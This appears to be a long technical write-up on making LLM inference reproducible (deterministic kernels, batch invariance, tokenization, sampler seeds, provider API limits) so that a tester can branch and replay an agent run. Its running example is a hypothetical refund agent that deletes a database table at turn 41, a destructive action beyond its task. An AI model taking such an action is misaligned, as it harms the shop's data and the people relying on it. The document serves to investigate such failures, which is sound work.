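Later that month, SGLang added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35%. The test sent 256 requests to Qwen3-8B on one H200 GPU, with prompts and replies of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The average covers two of the three attention libraries, with slowdowns of 24% to 46%. With the third, the slowdown was 45% to 55%. CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels once and then launch it with a single command,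 made the deterministic mode about 2.8 times as fast as it was without them.

SGLang also had to change how it divides long prompts. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive, the server can process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the attention splits are 2,048 tokens long. By default, SGLang would take all of one prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the other, stopping 144 tokens into its second split. The position of the cut depends on the length of someone else's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the other prompt and leaves the rest for the next round.

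For temperatures above zero, each request can include a seed, which SGLang uses to compute the random numbers for sampling. The same prompt and seed then give the same reply in any batch.

At launch, the mode supported only models without mixture-of-experts layers, on one or two GPUs. Two GPUs are a special case because adding their two results gives the same total in either order, even after rounding. With three or more, the order can change the total.

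### The built-in modes today

The operator turns on SGLang's deterministic mode with a flag when starting the server, and vLLM's with an environment variable. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and some AMD and Intel hardware, while an earlier version required an H100 or newer. A GPU's presence on the list does not prove that the mode works on it. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes a vLLM test that sometimes fails on L4 GPUs with the mode on but passes on other hardware.

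Both modes now use one conservative kernel for each operation. According to Xin and colleagues, they use a single configuration for the expert layers, combine results from several GPUs in a fixed order, and don't split attention.

Returning the same output every time can be much slower than the early figures suggest. Xin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs and measured the time per output token. With their deterministic modes on, SGLang took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as it did in standard mode, and vLLM took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM's deterministic mode reduced throughput by up to 74%, so the same work took up to 3.8 times as long. One decode step for 32 requests went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, mostly because matrix multiplication was slower.

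The mode also applies to everyone using the server. Gond and colleagues ran ten requests at once on SGLang, which generated a total of 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed a deterministic reply, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

SGLang's deterministic mode can also fail when requests in the same batch use different sampling methods. Xin and colleagues generated replies with fixed seeds while one other request in the batch used temperature zero or drew only from the most probable tokens. The seeded replies changed in all 20 tests. They stayed the same when every request used ordinary sampling with a temperature. A tester who runs seeded branches of the refund agent should therefore keep requests that use other sampling methods off the server.

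### Two attention kernels with one order of addition

Attention without splits wastes time at the end of a batch. If a GPU has 100 cores and the batch has 110 sequences, the cores process 100 sequences together, and then 90 cores sit idle while the last ten finish.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two kernels that together avoid this. One gives each sequence to a single core and handles the rounds in which every core is busy. The other handles the last, partly filled round by splitting each sequence across several cores, which exchange data through fast shared memory. DeepSeek wrote this second kernel to add the numbers in exactly the same order as the single-core kernel, so both kernels give the same result for a sequence and the server can use whichever is faster.

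For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped splitting sums in most cases. It reports that, with other optimizations, DeepGEMM matches or exceeds the speed of standard splitting in most major cases. DeepSeek uses these kernels in both training and serving so that a model produces bit-for-bit identical results in both.

*DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of the paired attention kernels negligible but gives no figures. DeepSeek built these kernels for its own form of attention, so a tester with a different model can't simply adopt them. DeepGEMM is easier to reuse, and SGLang's deterministic mode already includes it.

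### The same bits on any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the original run used four GPUs and the tester has two, because the number of GPUs also changes how the sums are grouped.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by arranging every sum as the same binary tree, within each GPU and between GPUs. Neighbouring numbers are paired and added, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. Take a computer that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

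- One GPU adding from left to right rounds back to 100 after every step and ends with 100.
- Two GPUs with two numbers each get 100 and 0.8, which add up to 100.8 and round to 101.
- With the tree, one GPU calculates (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) and also gets 101. Two GPUs each calculate one of the brackets, and four GPUs hold one number each, but the additions are the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with fixed random seeds on four models, using up to 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24 problems, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different outputs per problem with standard kernels and an average of 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels alone. Adding the tree reduced this to one. The batch-invariant kernels alone kept the output constant across batch sizes on one GPU and on two, but the one-GPU outputs didn't match the two-GPU outputs.

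The combined method took 22% to 63% longer than standard software in a test of Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of the slowdown, and the tree for another 5 to 30. Part of the slowdown comes from the extra partial sums that the kernel has to store. Zhang and colleagues have not yet optimized the kernel.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

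Gond and colleagues take a different approach in LLM-42, which they built on SGLang. The server generates tokens with its standard kernels and checks them afterwards:

1. It generates a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, in whatever batch it likes to use for speed.
2. It runs these tokens through the model again, all at once, to compute which token should follow each of them. This pass always has the same size, so its kernels always add in the same order.
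3. It keeps the generated tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token there with the one from the check, and discards everything after it.
4. It overwrites the KV cache with the values from the check and continues generating.

Suppose SELECT and DROP are nearly tied at turn 41, and the standard kernels produce SELECT when the server is quiet and DROP when it is busy. If the check produces DROP, the final reply contains DROP either way, because the user sees only tokens that have passed the check. Every check yields at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck repeating the same work.

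Checking many tokens at once is far more efficient than generating them one at a time. Longer windows make checking more efficient per token, but the server then discards more work when it finds a disagreement. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46.4% with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore groups short windows, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

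LLM-42's main advantage is letting users ask for determinism one request at a time. In the experiment with eleven requests, it generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. On a server receiving 12 chat requests per second, the median request took 2.21 seconds instead of 2.15 when 2% of requests were deterministic.

LLM-42 is less suited to agents because it can't reuse the KV cache from one turn to the next. It adds numbers in a different order when processing prompts than when processing generated tokens, so the stored values from turn 40 don't match those the server would compute from the prompt for turn 41. The server would have to reprocess the refund agent's whole history at each of its 60 turns.

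Models with experts also cause more disagreements. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of generated tokens with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that the last figure is so high because rounding can change which experts process a token. (MarginGate reduces the amount of checking by running the check only where the top candidates are close.)

Reports conflict on how LLM-42 performs when every request has to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but Xin and colleagues measured its throughput on chats at about 54% of that mode's. The results differ partly because SGLang's mode had improved in the meantime, running 1.76 times as fast in the newer version that Xin and colleagues used.

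### Keeping the batch the same size

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore controls the batch size and keeps the fast standard kernels.

The server processes each prompt by itself, so other requests can't affect its prefill. During decode, it pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy tokens. If the size is 256 and 200 requests are active, it adds 56 dummy tokens. It also turns off attention splits during decode, combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order, and ties each request's random numbers to the request instead of to its place in the batch.

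On Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3, CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's mode. The gains were smallest on a workload where a few long replies were still running after the rest had finished, so most of each batch was padding. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode whenever the padded size exceeded 64.

The refund tester could set the size to 149, one place for each branch. But agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, so many places would be empty at any moment. Prompts would also queue, because every branch sends a new one at each turn and the server prefills them one at a time.

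Zhao and colleagues prove that CoRun's output can't depend on other requests if the kernels behave as described. They tested this only briefly, running 32 prompts on each model, alone and in a batch of 32, for up to eight tokens. All the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly.

### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues start from the fact that many fast kernels are batch-invariant when their settings are fixed. The batch then affects the result only by changing which kernels and settings the software chooses.

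Their system, Detent, released in November 2026, keeps the fast kernels and makes the choice independent of the batch. It works in three stages:

1. The selection rules are written as a program in a restricted form of Python. A solver traces every path by which the batch could influence the choice of a kernel or setting, and finds the smallest set of values that blocks all the paths when held constant. Llama-3.1-70B needs six such values, three for attention and three for communication between GPUs. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs another three for its expert layers.
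2. A tuner tries permitted values on a sample of the expected traffic and picks the fastest. This took between 10 and 19 minutes per workload.
3. The server runs with those values fixed.

Detent doesn't make kernels batch-invariant, so it needs kernels that already are. Xin and colleagues rebuilt an attention kernel to use fixed-size splits, as Thinking Machines Lab's does. This keeps processing fast for long texts and lets the server reuse the KV cache between turns, which matters for an agent whose prompt repeats the whole history each turn.

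Averaged over each workload's loads, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard software, while the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. To test invariance, Xin and colleagues varied the other requests, the request's position in the batch, and how much of its prompt was already cached, then compared the exact probabilities of the first 16 tokens. Standard SGLang failed 9 of 26 tests with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, while Detent passed them all. Detent's accuracy on GSM8K was within about half a percentage point of that of SGLang's built-in mode.

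The speed depends on tuning the server for the traffic it will get. In the worst case, a server tuned for chats took 4.17 times as long on long documents as one tuned for long documents. Retuning can also change the output, because it can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The values chosen for a light load of GSM8K problems produced a different order from those chosen for heavier loads. If the shop retunes its server between the original run and the branches, the tester may no longer get the same reply at turn 41.

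Detent also can't give a batch-invariant result if the server converts numbers to an 8-bit format using a scale computed from the whole batch. Other people's requests then change the scale, whichever kernel the server uses.

### Why the reported costs can't be compared

| Method | Reported cost or gain | Compared with | Model and GPUs | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | 62% more total time | Standard vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1,000 short replies |
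| SGLang's mode at launch | 34.35% more total time | Standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 256 requests, prompts and replies of equal length |
| Tree-based kernels | 22–63% more time | Standard kernels in BF16 | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | Batches of 64 |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests | 3% more time per request (median) | Standard SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | Chats, 12 requests per second |
| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput | vLLM's mode | Three large models | Batches of chats, code edits and synthetic prompts |
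| Detent | 4–17% more time per output token | Standard vLLM and SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Chats and 8,000-token documents |

These figures would not give a fair ranking even if every test had measured the same thing. SGLang's mode alone has a cost of 34% in LMSYS's test, a 24% to 36% loss of throughput in Gond and colleagues' tests, and a latency of up to 6.34 times normal in Xin and colleagues' tests. (A 36% loss of throughput means that the work takes 56% longer.)

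Some of the highest figures result from how the load was set. Xin and colleagues sent requests at rates up to the maximum the standard software could handle. A mode half as fast can't keep up with that maximum, so requests pile up and wait longer and longer. When each method ran at a load it could handle, two of the worst combinations of mode, model and workload still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent, down from six or nine times.

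The added time also depends on the model and hardware. When Xin and colleagues ran the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, SGLang's mode added 39% to 49% to the median time per request, close to LMSYS's original figure, while Detent added 3.5% to 5.1%. This is the best evidence that Detent adds less time, because both methods were tested with the same model, GPU and requests. None of these tests used an agent whose prompts grow over 60 turns, so the tester would still have to measure the methods on the refund agent.

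### Choosing a method for the refund agent

A deterministic server makes individual branches repeatable, which is useful even for counting deletions, where identical bits aren't required. If branch 87 deletes the table, the tester can rerun it with the same seed and more logging, provided the sandbox and outside services also behave the same way.

A deterministic method can't reproduce a run that used the standard server software. If rounding in a busy batch led the original agent to write DROP, a deterministic server may write SELECT every time. The server has to use the deterministic method from the first turn of the original run. With a hosted model, the company that runs the server decides whether to do this.

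The simplest choice is to run one request at a time on a local model. The batch always contains one request, so the standard kernels can stay. SGLang also advises turning off its prefix cache, which changes how much of the prompt the server processes at once. It describes the results as "mostly deterministic". But the branches have to run one after another, so at about 70 seconds each, 149 branches take 2.9 hours, and longer if the server has to process the whole history at every turn.

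A deterministic mode for all traffic lets the branches run at the same time. It suits a tester who has the server to themselves, since it won't slow down other users. Selective determinism makes more sense on a shared server where the refund test is a small part of the traffic.

All three methods require the same model weights, number format, prompt tokens, sampling settings, seed, GPU type, and versions of the server software and its libraries. The number of GPUs must also stay the same, except with tree-based kernels. Each method also has its own required settings.

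| Choice | What else to keep fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | Prefix cache off, size of the pieces in which the server processes long prompts | Branches wait for one another |
| SGLang's or vLLM's mode | The mode itself, the attention library, the kind of sampling used by all requests | Slower replies for everyone |
| CoRun | The padded batch size | Wasted work when few requests are active |
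| Detent | The tuned values | Tuning for each kind of traffic |
| LLM-42 | The flag on each request, the size of the checking pass | Repeated processing of the history at every turn |

Before relying on any of these, the tester should send the refund agent's turn-41 prompt several times on its own, then alongside short and long requests, and then with part of it already in the cache. Comparing token probabilities is better than comparing text, because a small rounding difference can leave these replies unchanged but still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks later in the run. The test should also include replies as long as the agent's own.

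## Restarting the model in the middle of a run

During the original run, the server generated the refund agent's replies one token at a time. A tester who starts a branch after turn 40 sends those replies back as part of a long prompt. The server then processes many of their tokens at once or reads the values it needs from its cache. The tester supplies the prefix, so its tokens can't change, but the values the server computes for them can round differently, and every new token depends on those values.

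Suppose the history is 30,000 tokens long by the end of turn 40. The original server may have kept its KV cache between turns, adding tool results by prefill and the model's replies by decode. By the time the tester returns, that cache is gone. The first branch makes the server prefill all 30,000 tokens, perhaps in pieces of 8,192, and the other 148 branches may reuse the result. The server's computation can therefore differ between branches, as well as between a branch and the original run.

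### How often the next token changes

Karvonen and colleagues came close to measuring this. They took tokens that a model had generated one at a time and recomputed them in a single prefill pass with the same seed. The table shows how often the recomputed tokens matched the originals.

| Origin of the text (checked on one H200 with vLLM) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
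| Same setup | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Four H200s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face's library | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Same setup, different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The standard deviations behind these rounded figures imply that about 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.1% of tokens changed with the same setup. A branch is a slightly easier case because it generates its new tokens by decoding, as the original run did.

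The last row shows why a high match rate is weak evidence that a server used the seed correctly. Most tokens are so predictable that about four in five match even with the wrong seed.

### A definition that covers the branch point

A deterministic mode promises to remove these differences, but tests of such modes often vary only the batch. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a broader definition. For a request r, let v(r) be the list of its outputs in order, each consisting of the chosen token and the exact bits of the scores (logits) for all candidate tokens. A server is deterministic if, for any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt, the same initial sampler state and the same model and server configuration,

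v(r₁) ⪯ v(r₂) or v(r₂) ⪯ v(r₁),

where ⪯ means "is identical to the beginning of". One list may be shorter because its run stopped early, but the two must agree as far as both go. Everything else may vary, including the other requests and the contents of the cache.

This is enough for a branch after turn 40, where the request for turn 41 has the same prompt as in the original run. A branch in the middle of a reply also requires the server to compute the same scores for a given token history, whether it generated those tokens or received them in the prompt. For example, if the tester restarts after the 120th token of turn 41, those 120 tokens are output in the original run but part of the prompt in the branch.

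The definition does not require the answers to be right. Qin and colleagues point out that a server would meet the definition if it always returned scores of zero and the same token.

### Four tests of the deterministic modes

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one H200, each in standard and deterministic modes. They ran the deterministic modes with two attention libraries, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. In each comparison, they checked whether all the scores for the next token matched bit for bit.

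- **Batch:** they ran 32 prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight, in different orders.
- **Chunks:** they processed 18 prompts in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens and compared the results with processing each prompt in one piece.
- **Prefill against decode:** they generated a reply, then gave a separate copy of the server the prompt plus a growing part of that reply. They compared 128 positions for each of three prompts.
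- **Prefix reuse:** they processed a prompt with an empty cache and again after another request had filled the cache with all or part of it.

The numbers in the table are exact matches.

| Model and server | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
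| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| **Gemma3-4B** | | | | |
| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
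| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched in all 296 batch comparisons but in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, so a batch test alone would have missed the mismatches. On Gemma3-4B, Google's small open model, all four configurations had mismatches in every test.

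Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to specific causes. In some of Gemma3's layers, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs to hide tokens outside the window, which also changes how it divides up the work. Another user's long prompt can therefore change the rounding in the computation for the refund agent's short prompt. SGLang's Triton library uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, so fixing the number of attention splits doesn't make their results agree.

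The prompts were random tokens, with lengths chosen to fall near the points where servers change how they work, so these counts are not estimates for ordinary traffic. A mismatch means only that at least one score differed in at least one bit, which usually doesn't change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues didn't count changed tokens and say the mismatches are not necessarily bugs. Still, the table shows that a tester who wants exact repetition needs to test a deterministic mode with the particular model and attention library they use.

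### What Vosti's proofs cover

Vosti is the server that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition. They proved that it does so, in two parts.

The first part concerns the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. The proof treats each GPU operation as a black box that always gives a request the same result for the same input. It then shows by induction that every value in the cache equals the one the server would get by processing the same tokens from scratch. If this holds before a step, the scores computed in that step depend only on the request's own tokens, and the new values the server stores also match. Branching in the middle of a reply requires this stronger property.

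The engine also has to find the right cached values. Many caches look up a stretch of text by its hash, but two different texts can in principle have the same hash. Vosti uses hashes only to find candidates, then compares the actual tokens and their position before reusing any cached values.

The second part shows that the kernels behave as the first part assumes. A checking program compares two uses of the same kernel, such as processing a token alone and processing it among thousands of others, and proves that the token's numbers go through the same operations in the same order. For attention, prefill also visits later tokens, which a decode step never reaches, so the checker also proves that these visits leave the earlier token's running totals unchanged, down to the last bit.

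Qin and colleagues assume in their proofs that the compiler, the GPU, the checking program and the translation between the two parts work correctly. They also assume that the numbers in attention never become infinite or undefined, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. The guarantee applies to one fixed combination of model, number format, kernels, compiler and hardware.

Vosti runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest open models. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters.

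In a simulated agent workload with four sessions of six turns each, Vosti ran 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but slower than SGLang's. Its prefill was slower than both servers'. Slow prefill matters more for branching than for ordinary use because the first branch has to process the whole history, though later branches can reuse it from the cache.

### The exact tokens of the prefix

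Even a server with perfect arithmetic needs the same tokens as before, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". When the harness sends the text back, the server may split it into "hav" and "ing".

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how often a reply's tokens change when they are converted to text and the text is tokenized again. They generated 2,048 replies with each of four models in three settings. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics, 4.1% to 5.2% of replies had different tokens afterward. In every other setting, at most 0.39% did. The changes were small, averaging 2.6 tokens per affected reply.

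They add up over a long run. If each of the refund agent's 40 replies had a 0.39% chance of changing, the prefix would contain at least one change 14% of the time. At 5.2%, it would do so 88% of the time. (The refund agent's rates could differ, since these replies were solutions to arithmetic problems.)

A changed token can also prevent cache reuse without any error message, because servers look up cached values by token ID (*TokTier*, 2026). The server then has to process everything from that token onwards again, which brings back the differences between prefill and decode.

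Sending tool calls and messages through a parser can do more damage because it can change the text itself. Dong and Qin built nine cases in which a program parsed a tool call and wrote it out again, and the text changed in all nine. It also changed in four of six cases where they reapplied a chat template, the pattern that turns a list of messages into a prompt. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the counts don't show how often such changes happen in practice.

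The tester also needs to know which tokens to restore. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes how, with most chat interfaces, the server rebuilds the whole prompt from messages at every turn. This can split the same text into different tokens. If the model generated "h" and "aving" at turn 38, it may have received "hav" and "ing" from turn 39 onwards. Joining the generated tokens would then produce a prompt that the model never received.

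Rebuilding can also change the meaning of a token. A model may mark the parts of its reply with special tokens. If one of these markers leaks into the text, the server encodes it as ordinary characters the next time, and the model no longer processes it as a marker.

Some newer systems avoid retokenizing earlier text at each turn. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software for training models in which the server saves the token IDs of each prompt and reply. At the next turn, the server reuses them and tokenizes only the new text, such as a tool result. Branching from such a run requires the tokens that the model generated.

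The safest record is the exact list of input token IDs for each request. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a proxy that stores this list, along with the generated token IDs and the model version. When the harness changes the earlier history instead of only adding to it, the system starts a new segment from the new prompt. If the prompt changes for no known reason, the system keeps the run for inspection but doesn't train on it. A tester could likewise refuse to branch from a turn whose prompt doesn't follow from the one before.

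### Sampler state and the rest of the prompt

Restoring the sampler is simple between turns. vLLM creates a separate random number generator for each request that specifies a seed, and each turn is a new request, so the tester only has to send the seed from the log. If a branch starts in the middle of a reply, such as after the 120th token, sending the original seed would restart the generator at the first token's random numbers. The tester instead has to advance the generator by 120 draws or generate the reply again from its beginning.

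The same seed also has different effects in different software. vLLM draws a random number for every candidate token, but Karvonen and colleagues note that some other software, such as Hugging Face's library, draws a single number between 0 and 1. That software then adds up the tokens' probabilities in order and picks the token that takes the total past that number. Both methods give any particular token the same chance of being picked, but they can pick different tokens from the same seed.

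When counting deletions, the tester has to replace the logged seed with a new one for each branch.

Logging the system prompt and tool definitions that the harness sends may not capture the model's full input, because some servers add text. Karvonen and colleagues compared five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy at temperature zero. Three diverged noticeably from their copy, and two of those three used an older chat template with an older system prompt. Moving a run to another host could therefore change the agent's instructions even if the tester edits nothing.

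To restart the model from a point after a compaction, the tester needs the logged summary, because asking the model for a new one would probably produce different text. The log should also show which request first contained the summary, because a compaction may take effect some turns after it starts. For example, Anthropic's server-side compaction can prepare the summary in the background while the agent continues.

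### What providers let a tester set

If a model is available only through a provider's API, the tester can't restore the cache, choose the kernels or check the arithmetic. The tester can control only the settings the provider offers, and several of these have become more restrictive.

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, and its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" for two models. Each response also included a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes its servers in ways that may affect the output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still describes the seed setting and the fingerprint for Chat Completions, its older interface, but OpenAI recommends the newer Responses interface for new projects. A user reports in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*,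 that Responses has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is marked as deprecated.

Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, says its seed setting makes a best effort to repeat results but doesn't guarantee it. It warns that results become less repeatable when a request allows longer replies. A tester can therefore take a changed fingerprint as a sign that something is different, but may get a different reply even when the fingerprint is the same.

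Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature, top_p and top_k sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2, as for some earlier Claude models. Prefilling, where the developer writes the beginning of the model's reply, returns an error, so a branch cannot start in the middle of a reply. For example, a developer cannot begin turn 41 with SELECT to see what the agent would have done next.

A model's name doesn't identify everything that affects its output. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. Many text watermarks influence which tokens the server picks. If this one does too, a branch run after its introduction could differ from a run made before it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a more serious case, a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens.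 If such a bug caused the deletion at turn 41, branches run after the bug was fixed would never reproduce the deletion.

### Hidden reasoning

Claude models usually reason before they reply. The API returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", and the harness sends the blocks back at each turn so that the model can use them. Anthropic says that any readable text in a block is only a summary of the reasoning, so the tester can't rebuild a lost block from the visible log.

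According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each of these blocks comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything before a block has changed, the request fails. Developers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and the model then continues without that part of its reasoning.

The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced it because people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which they then used to train other models. But testers also edit conversations when they want to change one thing in a branch.

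If the tester adds "never delete data" to the refund agent's system prompt, the API rejects the request or removes the reasoning from all 40 turns, because the system prompt comes before every thinking block. The unchanged branches keep their reasoning, so if they delete the table more often, either the new line or the missing reasoning could explain the difference. Anthropic warns that removing thinking blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which suggests that the model redoes some of the lost reasoning.

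There are two ways around this:

- The tester can add a harmless line to the system prompt of the unchanged branches, so that both groups lose their reasoning. The comparison is then fair, but neither group is in quite the same state as the original agent.
- The tester can put the new instruction at the end of the conversation, as a system message after turn 40. This leaves everything before the thinking blocks alone. However, it tests a late reminder, which may work better or worse than an instruction that was there from the start.

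Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only for the account that created them or one linked to it. If the shop gives its log to an outside testing firm, the API removes the reasoning from the firm's requests and still answers, without returning an error. According to Anthropic, the response lists any blocks the API removed, so the firm should check that list before counting deletions.

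### Which branches remain possible

*Causal Agent Replay* describes five things a tester can do at a chosen step: resample the agent's action, dictate the action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier context, or switch to another model. A tester who runs an open model on their own server can do all five and can also start the model in the middle of a reply, but Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5.2 allow less.

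| Branch after turn 40 | With Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Draw turn 41 again | Possible with all the reasoning, from the original account or a linked one |
| Dictate turn 41 and let the model continue | Should work for a complete turn, which would contain no reasoning; dictating only its beginning returns an error |
| Replace the last tool result of turn 40 | Should keep all the reasoning, because the result comes after the last thinking block |
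| Replace a tool result from turn 12 | Only without the reasoning from turn 13 onwards |
| Edit the system prompt or a tool definition | Only without any of the earlier reasoning |
| Switch to another model | The API removes the reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced |

On Anthropic's own API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves to Fable 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. A tester can therefore check whether Fable 5.2 would have deleted the table in a run that Opus 5.5 began. The reverse switch loses the reasoning, so a tester couldn't tell whether a different result came from the new model or the missing reasoning.

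The tester can't fix the sampler or the server's arithmetic for any of these models, so exact repetition isn't possible. The tester can still count deletions, because each new request gets a fresh draw without a seed and small rounding differences barely affect the deletion rate. The tester should send the branches over a short period, so that the provider's servers are less likely to change during the test, and should mix changed and unchanged branches instead of running one group after the other.

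### When the model is retired

No kind of branch is possible once the provider withdraws the model. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Newer models come with a minimum period before retirement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and says that the model will not be retired until at least a year later.

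If the refund agent had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mid-November, the shop would have had about two weeks to branch from turn 40 before the model was retired. The saved sandbox, the log, and a replay from record would still work after that. A newer model could continue from the same point, but the measured deletion rate would be the newer model's. A shop that expects to investigate failures later should record the retirement date with each run and run its unchanged branches while the original model is still available. With an open model, it can avoid the deadline by keeping a copy of the weights and the server software.

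## Telling a real difference between branches from noise

Suppose the tester starts 100 branches from the end of turn 40, and 12 of them delete the table. The tester then adds the line "never delete data" and starts another 100, and 5 of those delete it. Both rates are higher than the 1 in 50 assumed so far. The new line may have helped, or the two groups may differ by chance.

To estimate how often the agent deletes the table, a tester needs to restore the saved state accurately and sample many runs from it. The runs don't have to repeat the original exactly. Blaming the deletion on a particular turn is harder because the agent's later actions are also partly random. The tester has to hold that randomness fixed or average over it by sampling from several starting points.

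### How much identical runs vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation for any pairing of model and harness. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B with one harness solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

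The runs split early. For Qwen3-32B at temperature zero with the simpler harness, the median position of the first different token was 32. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

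Results on individual tasks can vary between runs even when the average score is stable, and a tester investigating one failure faces this larger variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same configuration had overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

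Some newer models vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building web applications, reports a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate.

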